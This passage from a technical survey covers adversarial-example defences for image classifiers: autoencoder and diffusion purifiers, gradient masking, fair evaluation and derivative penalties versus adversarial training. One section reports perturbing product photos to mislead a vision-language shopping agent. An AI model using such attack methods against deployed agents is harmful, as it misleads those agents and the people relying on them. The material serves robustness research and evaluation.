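The autoencoder in the last column was trained on attacks against the same classifier. It also worked on attacks against the other three, with errors of at most 9.2%, so adversarial examples for different networks evidently have much in common.

All these adversarial examples targeted the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one network and built new adversarial examples against the pair. The average change needed was smaller than before. It fell from 0.084–0.098 for the classifiers alone to 0.038–0.051 with the autoencoder in front, and the convolutional network lost the most (0.095 to 0.038). They report the same weakness for the DAE, without figures. (They define their measure as the mean squared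 change per pixel, but the values resemble the root-mean-square figures of Szegedy and colleagues, so the formula probably lacks a square root.)

### Why the pair was easier to fool

Let s be a classifier's score for the correct class and r the denoiser. By the chain rule, a small change δ to the input changes the score of the combined network by

∇s(r(x)) · J_r(x)δ.

An attack on the classifier alone ignores J_r, and the denoiser shrinks most of the resulting changes as it would noise. An attack on the denoiser and classifier together can search for a direction that J_r enlarges and that also affects the classifier's output.

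Suppose the classifier's score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The denoiser triples a change in one input direction, and the classifier's score changes by 0.6 per unit along the resulting output direction. The combined slope is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the attacker needs to move the input a little over half the original distance, even if the denoiser erases changes in every other direction.

A good denoiser must have such directions, because it is steep between data points. The defence can still work. In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, the best denoiser, tanh(4x), is steepest halfway between the points, as far as possible from both. If a poor classifier had its boundary at 0.9, adding this denoiser would move the whole system's boundary to 0.37, farther from the data point at +1.

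A trained denoiser causes problems when its steep region is somewhere else. Gu and Rigazio suggest that their autoencoder had extra blind spots because it trained without knowledge of the classification task, and they attribute the DAE's weakness to imperfect training. Imperfect training is likely, because a change of 0.05 per pixel has a total length of about 1.4 on a 784-pixel image. If the weak points of the DAE with σ = 0.1 were about that far away, they were 14 standard deviations of the noise away, and training would never have sampled them.

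Gu and Rigazio concluded that the whole network has to be trained jointly for robustness, and proposed the Deep Contractive Network, which penalises derivatives in the classifier itself. Many other researchers kept the classifier fixed and looked for a better denoiser.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced in 2017, used autoencoders trained on normal images. It rejected any input that its detector autoencoders reconstructed badly, and replaced each remaining input with another autoencoder's reconstruction before classification. It picked its autoencoders at random from a larger collection so that an attacker would not know which ones were in use. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that adversarial examples built against other autoencoders of the same kind also fooled MagNet.

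Fangzhou Liao and colleagues addressed the first of Gu and Rigazio's explanations with the high-level representation guided denoiser, which uses the classifier to train the denoiser. Its loss compares the classifier's top-layer outputs for the denoised and the original image, because a pixel error too small to see can grow as it passes through the classifier. The method won the defence track of a 2017 competition in which the attackers could not see the defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

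Other researchers tried more powerful models of natural images. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the line from denoising autoencoders through generative adversarial networks and other image generators to DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022. DiffPure purifies an image with a pretrained diffusion model:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, up to a chosen level.
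2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level, removing the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

DiffPure adds noise to the input, which should mask the attacker's change, and a diffusion model should then rebuild a plausible image from what remains. Unlike certified denoised smoothing, DiffPure does not take a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies, and it has no proof of robustness.

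The argument for adding noise before denoising is that it makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. Nie and colleagues proved this for the two distributions as a whole, but Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that it doesn't guarantee that an individual image comes back as the same class. With enough noise, a sample that started near +1 can end up near −1. The noise level therefore has to be high enough to hide the attack and low enough to preserve the class, and for a strong attack there may be no level that does both well.

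Purification is still attractive in practice because it doesn't require retraining the classifier and isn't tied to one attack or norm. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, also looked competitive with adversarial training.

### Why the early figures were too high

Attacking a purifier and classifier together requires the gradient of the classifier's loss through every denoising step. Standard software stores all the intermediate results, and with hundreds of steps they may not fit in a GPU's memory. DiffPure's evaluation used an approximation that needs less memory. Another common shortcut calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. That is reasonable for a light blur, but a diffusion model alters even clean images substantially, so the gradient points in a poor direction for the attack.

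Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculated the exact gradient by recomputing intermediate images when needed instead of storing everything. The table shows the effect on DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first and last rows are from their tests on 510 images, and the middle row is the original result.

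| Gradient available to the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Purifier treated as returning its input | 86.08 |
| DiffPure's original approximation | 70.64 |
| Exact | 42.75 |

The last figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. It agrees reasonably well with two earlier re-evaluations that Liu and Wei cite, at 46.84% and 45.83%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and changes of up to 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% on only 100 images, compared with the 40.93% originally reported. The largest fall was for a purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of image generator, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.80% with the shortcut and 6.08% with exact gradients.

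Randomness causes a separate problem. DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so an attacker who calculates a gradient through one run is attacking a slightly different function from the one that will process the final image. The usual remedy is to average gradients over several runs, but Liu and Wei argue that this still leaves the attack far from optimal. Attacks they built for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack for a given set to 0.17.

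They then let the attack use the same random numbers as the defence. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion purifier's robust accuracy was 71.9% against an attack using single runs, 59.3% with averaging and 23.7% with the random numbers fixed. On ImageNet, at 4/255, fixing the random numbers reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Liu and Wei treat the difference as gradient masking, meaning robustness that exists only because the attack's gradients are poor. Whether that is fair depends on what the attacker can know. If the defender draws secret random numbers after receiving the image, no real attacker can tailor the change to them, so the 23.7% comes from an attacker more powerful than any real one. But 59.3% is only an upper bound for the realistic case, because a better attack might find changes that work for most random draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids the dispute by using a deterministic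 purifier, and tests it against an attacker who has full knowledge of the random number generator but still uses approximate gradients.

Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An attack that stops at the first random run giving a wrong label may count a fluke as a success. One earlier evaluation of DiffPure reported a robust accuracy of 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran its attack and purified each resulting image 50 times before scoring it, the figure rose to 61.57%. Their own attack, scored in the same way, gave the 42.75% in the table. They also repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. The results ranged from 48% to 58% when they purified each image once before scoring it, and from 55% to 58% when they purified it 50 times.

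### What a purifier does to a perturbation

Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification, despite its name, moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their clean originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. It also made the images less similar to the originals on a measure of visual structure. The distance grew for several kinds of attack, for random noise, and with a deterministic version of the purifier.

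Most of the displacement comes from the purifier's own noise. Purifying one clean image repeatedly gave results about 3.28 from their average. With the random numbers fixed, however, the purifier was strongly contractive. Inputs scattered about 1.00 from an image produced outputs only 0.24 from their average. The purifier therefore brings neighbouring inputs closer together, but around a point some distance from the original image.

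Liu and Wei quantified this by measuring the contraction ratio described earlier for the whole purifier instead of an encoder, using random changes the same size as the attack. The table gives the results for one diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, where more diffusion steps mean more added noise.

| Diffusion steps | Contraction ratio | Robust accuracy with fixed random numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
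| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |

Robust accuracy was higher when contraction was stronger, and results from two other ways of running the diffusion model fell on the same curve. This is because the defence holds for an image if contraction shrinks the adversarial perturbation to less than the distance between the purified clean image and the classifier's nearest error.

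The table also shows that contraction on average does not guarantee robustness. At 100 steps the purifier removes more than three quarters of a random change, yet the attack still succeeds on most images. Liu and Wei's theoretical analysis suggests that this happens because diffusion models compress changes that move an image off the data manifold but largely preserve changes along it.

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* about a wider range of purifiers, from simple filters and JPEG compression to diffusion models. They moved every pixel value of an image up or down by 16/255 in five random patterns, and compared the purifier's output for each pattern with its output for the unaltered image, averaging over ten runs each time.

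If a pixel's output barely moved under any of the patterns, the purifier had cancelled the change there, which was fairly rare. At many more pixels, the output always moved in the same direction, whether the input had gone up or down. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect a perturbation and seldom reverse it. The evidence comes from random changes, so it describes a purifier's typical response and not its response to an attack, but it fits the distances that Liu and Wei measured after real attacks.

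The remaining pixels, where the output still depended on the particular change, overlapped from one purifier to another, which suggested that one attack might work against many of them. Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples with changes of up to 4/255 through a three-step diffusion purifier, then tried them on eight others without adjustment. The attack fooled the eight systems on 58.0% to 96.2% of 500 ImageNet-style images that every system had classified correctly beforehand.

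For DiffPure the figure was 63.6%. An attack that ignored purification fooled it on only 6.0%, so testing with that attack alone would have made DiffPure look very well protected. The experiment shows that hiding only the purifier is a weak defence. It doesn't cover a completely secret system, because all the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew.

### Purifiers and adversarial training at the same attack size

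Two purifiers from 2026 improve considerably on DiffPure. One of them, NADD, by Nguyen and colleagues, adds much more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the image's class, it pulls the image towards a target during the early denoising steps. The target is a random point a limited distance from the input, because the input itself may be an adversarial example. The pull has to stop before denoising ends. When it didn't, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's change along with the image.

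*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden patches of an image. An adversarial change makes such a network attend to irrelevant patches, which worsens its reconstruction. AMRM-Pure adjusts the input in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, then classifies it. The strongest version uses a diffusion model with the same masked design, fine-tuned with a classification loss, so its purifier learns something about the labels.

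The next table compares these systems with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. All the classifiers have the same architecture, and the results are percentages. The third column gives results under projected gradient descent, with gradients averaged over the purifier's random draws. The last column gives results under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
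|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.06 |
| NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | 75.83 |
| Adversarial training, in the NADD comparison | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 |
| Adversarial training, in the AMRM-Pure comparison | 91.12 | not given | 63.35 |

Under AutoAttack, both new purifiers beat adversarial training, AMRM-Pure by 12 percentage points. But accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure for each defence matters most. That figure comes from AutoAttack for the adversarially trained model with results for both attacks, but from projected gradient descent for all three purifiers, often by a wide margin. Dou and colleagues write that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences, and they use it only in their comparison with adversarial training.

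Judged by the lowest figure in each row, adversarial training is slightly ahead at just over 63%, followed by AMRM-Pure at 62.13% and NADD at 59.52%. The purifiers were tested on 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so AMRM-Pure is roughly level with adversarial training on this test. By the same measure, AMRM-Pure trails by more on two other data sets, scoring 29.91% against 35.65% on CIFAR-100 and 55.90% against 61.85% on photographs of house numbers.

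There are also stronger adversarially trained models than these. *Auto-ART* includes one with 70.69% robust accuracy, well above every purifier's lowest figure. Its classifier may be larger, so size could account for part of the lead.

The purifiers do better in two other comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, NADD's lowest result is 81.03%, compared with 78.80% for the best of three adversarially trained models with the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD's robust accuracy is 44.23%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained model they list. NADD also classifies 76.23% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 63.86% for that model. However, the ImageNet robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 NADD scored almost 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent.

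NADD takes about one second to purify an ImageNet image on a fast GPU, whereas an earlier system that repeated purification eight times took 47 seconds. Adversarial training does not increase classification time, because all its extra computation happens during training.

### What a fair test needs

The most recent of these evaluations, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses web pages rather than small photographs. It puts purifiers in front of a vision-language agent, a model that reads a web page as an image and chooses an action. In the main task, the agent has to find a named product among five on a shop page, and the attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. People can see a change of that size but still recognise the product.

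A fair test needs an attacker who knows the whole system. With a diffusion purifier in place, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of the attacked pages when the attacker knew only the agent's model, and on at most 57.5% when the attack also accounted for the purifier. With JPEG compression instead, the agent's accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 8.3%. The test should also include adversarial examples built against other purifiers, since these sometimes succeed where a direct attack has poor gradients.

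Lin and colleagues ask for two checks on the attack itself. The first is to run it for longer and see whether accuracy is still falling. The second is to give it a larger perturbation limit, which should never make accuracy rise. If accuracy does rise, the gradients are at fault. Exact gradients are best when there is enough compute to calculate them. Anyone testing a random purifier should state whether the attacker knows the random numbers, and should score every image over enough fresh runs that chance doesn't decide the result.

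Accuracy on unaltered inputs matters as much, and it has to be measured on the inputs the system will actually receive. Shrinking images to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects is harmless for many photographs, but it lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at its original resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points when the agent took a majority vote over 20 purified copies, and to 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four copies.

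A purifier should also be compared with simple defences that lose equally little accuracy on unaltered inputs. Lin and colleagues used JPEG compression, coarser colours, plain noise, and diffusion purification at one fixed noise level. Against attackers unaware of the defence, a purifier that estimates how much noise to add to each image kept 56.7% accuracy, while the fixed level with the same accuracy loss on clean pages kept 75.0%. The estimator treated smooth, visible changes as ordinary image content, so it added too little noise. For comparisons with adversarial training, both defences should be tested with the same perturbation limit in the same norm, each against the attack that lowers its accuracy most.

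Finally, the test needs enough images to tell the defences apart. Strong attacks on diffusion models are slow, so many of these results rest on a few hundred images or fewer. Lin and colleagues attacked 60 pages in their main test of informed attackers, and the 95% interval around their 57.5% result runs from 45% to 70%.

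## Penalising the derivatives of a classifier

A contractive penalty can also be applied to a classifier's outputs, so that the whole network is trained for robustness. Gu and Rigazio recommended training the whole network this way after they fooled their denoiser and classifier together. In a CAE, the penalty competes with reconstruction, which keeps the encoder sensitive to every direction in which the data vary. A classifier needs to stay sensitive only to changes that separate the classes, so the penalty can also reduce its sensitivity to other changes along the data manifold, such as a digit moving up the image.

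Penalising a network's derivatives is an older idea than the CAE. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the network's derivatives with respect to its input. One pass of backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. The aim was better accuracy on new examples, since a small change to an input should rarely change its label.

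### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio turned this kind of penalty against adversarial examples. Ideally, they would have added λ‖J_y(x)‖_F to the classification loss, where J_y is the Jacobian of the network's output y with respect to its input x. They considered this too expensive for a deep network and penalised each layer separately instead:

L + Σ_j λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖_F,

where h_0 is the input and h_j is the output of layer j. Each term is as cheap to compute as the penalty of a single-layer CAE.

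As with stacked CAEs, making every layer's norm small also makes the full norm small. But the full norm can also be small because one layer shrinks what another has enlarged, and the layer-wise penalty still penalises the enlargement. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that their approximation limits the network's capacity and may miss the best solution of the full problem.

They trained contractive versions of their four MNIST classifiers to nearly the original accuracy and built new adversarial examples against each. The table gives each network's error rate on unaltered digits and the average change per pixel needed to fool it.

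| Classifier | Error, original | Error, contractive | Change needed, original | Change needed, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded every time, but its changes had to be between 8% and 27% larger. That increase is the useful measure because the attack had no fixed size limit.

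For the network with 200 units per layer, training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) on the input raised the change needed to fool the network from 0.087 to 0.095. Adding noise to the hidden layers as well raised it to 0.099. This was four fifths of the gain from the contractive penalty, with the same 2.0% error. Combining the penalty with input noise raised the necessary change to 0.108.

### Saturation and missing gradients

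Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, rejected the layer-wise penalty because it was slow for wide layers and reduced accuracy. They adapted a simpler penalty that Goroshin and LeCun proposed for autoencoders in 2013, which pushes every unit towards a flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid unit with output h_j, they penalised the slope h_j(1 − h_j). Unlike the CAE's penalty, this one does not include the unit's weights, so it restricts their growth less.

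On MNIST, their saturated networks kept 94–98% accuracy under the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changed each pixel by up to 0.25. Adversarially trained versions kept 82–91%. The saturated networks, which had not trained on any adversarial examples, also seemed to resist iterative attacks.

Less than two weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017) rebuilt such networks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* and found that the attack had failed for numerical reasons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

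| Network | Unaltered digits | Standard attack | Attack with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98 | 2.5 | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| Rectified linear, ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | not needed |
| Rectified linear, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient element, so even a tiny gradient would be enough if the computer could represent it. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with an input of 20 outputs exactly 1, so its computed slope is exactly 0 instead of about 0.000000002. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient elements were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged.

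Brendel and Bethge addressed this by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, then testing the resulting image on the unmodified network. Dividing the sigmoid's input by 4, for example, still gives an output of 0.993, but the slope is now 0.007, which is large enough to use. They did not have the source code, so they could not rule out that their reconstruction differed from the original networks.

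The CAE's penalty can have the same problem, because saturation is one way to lower it. In the earlier example, doubling a saturated unit's weights and offset sharply reduced its penalty but left its steepest point where it was. An attacker has to move the input as far as before, but has a much smaller gradient to follow. A network with a low penalty can therefore be harder to attack with gradients without being any more robust.

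### Checks for gradient masking

One can first count the gradient elements that are exactly zero and, if there are many, attack a smoother copy of the network and transfer the result to the original. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, did something similar with defensive distillation, which trains a classifier at a high temperature. The temperature divides the logits, the class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. A network trained at a temperature of 100 looked robust when they attacked it at 1 but was fragile when they attacked it at 100.

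Another check is to use attacks that need no gradient. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. SPSA estimates a direction by comparing the loss at random nearby points. If either finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradients were misleading. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, ran four different attacks on each image and kept the smallest change that caused a misclassification. Projected gradient descent found the smallest change for most images, but one of the other attacks did so for a significant share.

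The attacker's choice of loss can also affect measured robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.3% robust accuracy against an attack that targeted whichever wrong class was currently closest, but 49.8% against one that tried every wrong class in turn. The longer attacks and larger perturbation limits recommended for testing purifiers are useful here too.

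### Estimating the full Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues made the full penalty practical to compute, so classifiers no longer needed the layer-wise substitute. They argue that the substitute restricts the network more than necessary, and cite later reports that it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and added little robustness.

For a classifier with C classes, the exact Jacobian of the logits takes C backward passes. As in the estimate for deep encoders, Hoffman and colleagues use a random vector v, here of length 1 with one component per class, and compute the gradient of v·z with respect to x, where z is the vector of logits. This takes one backward pass and gives Jᵀv. On average,

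C‖Jᵀv‖² = ‖J‖²_F.

With 100 images per batch, one random vector per image gave practically the same network as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

The penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%. Weight decay reduced the norm only to 4.6. The penalised network was also more accurate than the others, including an adversarially trained one, under random noise and two strong attacks. The comparison with adversarial training is weak, because that network was trained on one-step changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the attacks allowed about 0.125.

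*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same random projection to improve ordinary accuracy. It also found that penalising the logits works somewhat better than penalising the probabilities. A plausible reason is that the softmax saturates, so when the classifier is very confident, its probabilities barely change even if the logits do. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids the extra differentiation by measuring how far the output moves when small Gaussian noise is added to the input.

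Moving the penalty from an encoder to a classifier also narrows the gap between average and worst-case sensitivity. The Jacobian of C logits has at most C nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is at most √C times its spectral norm. For ten classes, √C is about 3.2. For the gradient of a single number, such as the loss, the two norms are equal. An encoder with 1,000 hidden units and 784 inputs allows a factor of up to 28. The main unsolved problem for a classifier is the distance over which the derivative stays small.

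### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The loss is a single number, so computing its gradient takes only one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes. Which norm of the gradient to penalise depends on the attack. If the loss were linear, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε would move every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, increasing it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. A defence against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm. By the same reasoning, a defence against ℓ2 attacks should penalise the ℓ2 norm.

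Finlay and Oberman derived a condition under which no change of size ε can fool a classifier. Let M(x) be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and let ω(ε) be the most by which a change of size ε can reduce the margin beyond the linear prediction. The prediction is safe if

M(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇M(x)‖,

with the norm that matches the attack. So the margin has to be large, its gradient small and the linear prediction accurate. Dividing all the scores by 100 makes the gradient 100 times smaller but shrinks the margin and ω(ε) equally, so the condition is no easier to meet. This is the same loophole as shrinking the code in a CAE. Here the classification loss works against it, because it rewards confident correct predictions. In practice one can only estimate ω(ε), so the condition does not provide a certificate for a real network.

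Double backpropagation was too slow for large networks, so they replaced the gradient's squared length by a finite difference,

‖∇L(x)‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²,

where d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient and h is a small step. One ordinary pass finds d, and a second differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights while holding d fixed. On ImageNet, this increased the training time from about 20 hours to 33.

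The finite difference also includes some of the error in the linear prediction, which Finlay and Oberman count as an advantage. But with h = 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the step changes a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.05 gray levels, while the usual attack may change it by eight.

Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this. At an attack limit of 2/255, the penalised network had an error of 18.5%, compared with 16.8% and 22.9% for two adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, its error was 58.7%, compared with 46.0% for the network adversarially trained at that limit. The penalised network made fewer mistakes on unaltered images (9.0% against 16.3%) and trained in less than half the time.

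### Extending the flat region

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. They found that the second derivatives of its loss with respect to the input shrank sharply, making the loss almost linear around the data. As a result, with perturbations limited to 4/255, a one-step attack worked nearly as well as a 20-step attack on the fine-tuned network, leaving 61.0% accuracy compared with 56.9%. The same attacks left the original network with 38.0% and 0.2% accuracy.

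A quadratic approximation of the loss shows why curvature matters. Let s be the length of the gradient at x, c the increase in loss needed for an error, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. Within this approximation, the nearest error is at a distance of at least

(s/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1).

With s = c = 1, the distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, 0.36 when ν = 10 and 0.13 when ν = 100. The gradient is the same in all three cases, so a penalty on the gradient alone would be the same too.

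Their method, CURE, therefore adds the penalty

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where h is a fixed distance and z has length 1 and follows the signs of the gradient. It resembles the term that Rifai and colleagues added in the higher-order CAE, which compares Jacobians at x and at a randomly shifted point. CURE shifts the input in a direction where the loss tends to curve most. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

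In a rectified linear network, the finite step also lets the penalty depend on the network's behaviour outside the linear piece around x. Within that piece, the logits' exact second derivatives are zero.

The CURE network passed the usual checks for gradient masking. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.4% after 20 attack steps, 41.1% after 100, and 44.5% under SPSA. Qin and colleagues later measured a robust accuracy of 37.6% for a published CURE network under their strongest attack.

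Their own method, the local linearity regulariser, checks the whole range that the attacker can use. For a change δ, the loss departs from its linear prediction by

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

Let γ be the loss's largest departure from linearity over all allowed δ. The loss can then change by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, so the method penalises both γ and the linear term at the δ where the departure is largest. Finding that δ requires a search much like the inner step of adversarial training, but it maximises the departure from linearity instead of the loss.

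This search needs fewer steps than adversarial training does. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with only one or two steps, γ grew to around 10 and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. The networks had learned a loss so jagged that the short attack used in training failed. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy about 46%. A network trained to minimise γ with only two steps reached 44.5%. Two steps were also enough on ImageNet, where training took 7 hours, compared with 36 for 30-step adversarial training.

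### Smooth activation functions

For years, researchers could not get competitive results on ImageNet by penalising the gradient at unaltered images alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close to matching adversarial training with a transformer. They minimised a weighted sum of the classification loss and the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient, scaled to an attack of 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that size, the network had 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training on the same architecture, and its training took 63% as much computation.

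The main difference from earlier attempts was the activation function. To isolate its effect, they replaced the rectified linear units in a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU, and trained each version both ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Rectified linear | 16.9 | 6.8 |
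| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial training | Rectified linear | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.6 | 33.4 |

A rectified linear unit has a slope of either 0 or 1, so the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The penalty has no derivative at the jump, and gradient descent may fail to reduce it. The slope of a smooth unit changes gradually, so the penalty has a derivative that training can follow. Rectified linear networks can still benefit from such a penalty, as Finlay and Oberman found on CIFAR-10, but in these experiments they failed at the strength needed to match adversarial training. Training also collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

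Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in the image, without penalising the size of those gradients. Its robust accuracy was 35%, compared with zero for the ordinary network.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Each row of the table compares a penalty with adversarial training on the same architecture. Where a paper tested several networks on the same data, the row uses the highest reported robustness. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the attack limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

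| Penalty | Data | Unaltered, penalty | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, penalty | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient (Finlay and Oberman) | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Curvature (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | ImageNet | 72.7 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 39.7 |
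| Loss gradient (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | ImageNet | 76.3 | 77.2 | 52.5 | 56.1 |

Only the local linearity penalty beats adversarial training, and it is also the only penalty whose training searches the full range of perturbations allowed to the attacker. Its ImageNet result was measured on 1,000 images with a weaker attack than the one used on CIFAR-10, because targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken days. Its advantage disappears on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 16/255, where both methods have about 6% robust accuracy and the penalised network labels only 51.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 64.1% for the adversarially trained network.

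Penalties computed only at the data points, or very close to them, fall further behind adversarial training as the attack grows. With a slightly weaker gradient penalty than the one in the table, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gap was 0.4 percentage points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gap could be wider at the smaller limits if the adversarially trained network had been trained for them.

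Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain why the two approaches give such similar networks. The power method finds the leading singular direction of a matrix J by multiplying a vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescaling it, and repeating. Each round multiplies the component along a singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the leading direction soon dominates. An iterative attack does much the same, because the forward pass carries the change in the input through the network and the backward pass carries the result back.

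One form of adversarial training, in which the attack tries to move the logits as far as possible from their original values, is provably equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian at the data. This norm is the length of the largest output change that the Jacobian gives for an input change of length 1, and it equals the spectral norm when both lengths are ℓ2. The equivalence relies on a linear approximation of the network, which is exact only while no rectified linear unit switches on or off.

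For small changes to the input, adversarial training penalises the largest response, whereas the contractive penalty sums the squares of all the responses. For larger changes, the attack can follow the loss across many linear pieces of the network, but the derivative at x describes only the piece containing x. In their experiments, adversarial training and a direct penalty on the spectral norm both made networks much more linear around the data. This is compatible with the very short departure scales of adversarially trained encoders, because those scales measure error relative to the derivative, which has itself become very small.

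Roth and colleagues also warn against penalising sensitivity everywhere. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply in the empty regions between classes. Penalising a bound on sensitivity over the whole input space, such as the product of the layers' spectral norms, discourages those harmless transitions, whereas a penalty applied only at the data does not.

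### Recent penalties

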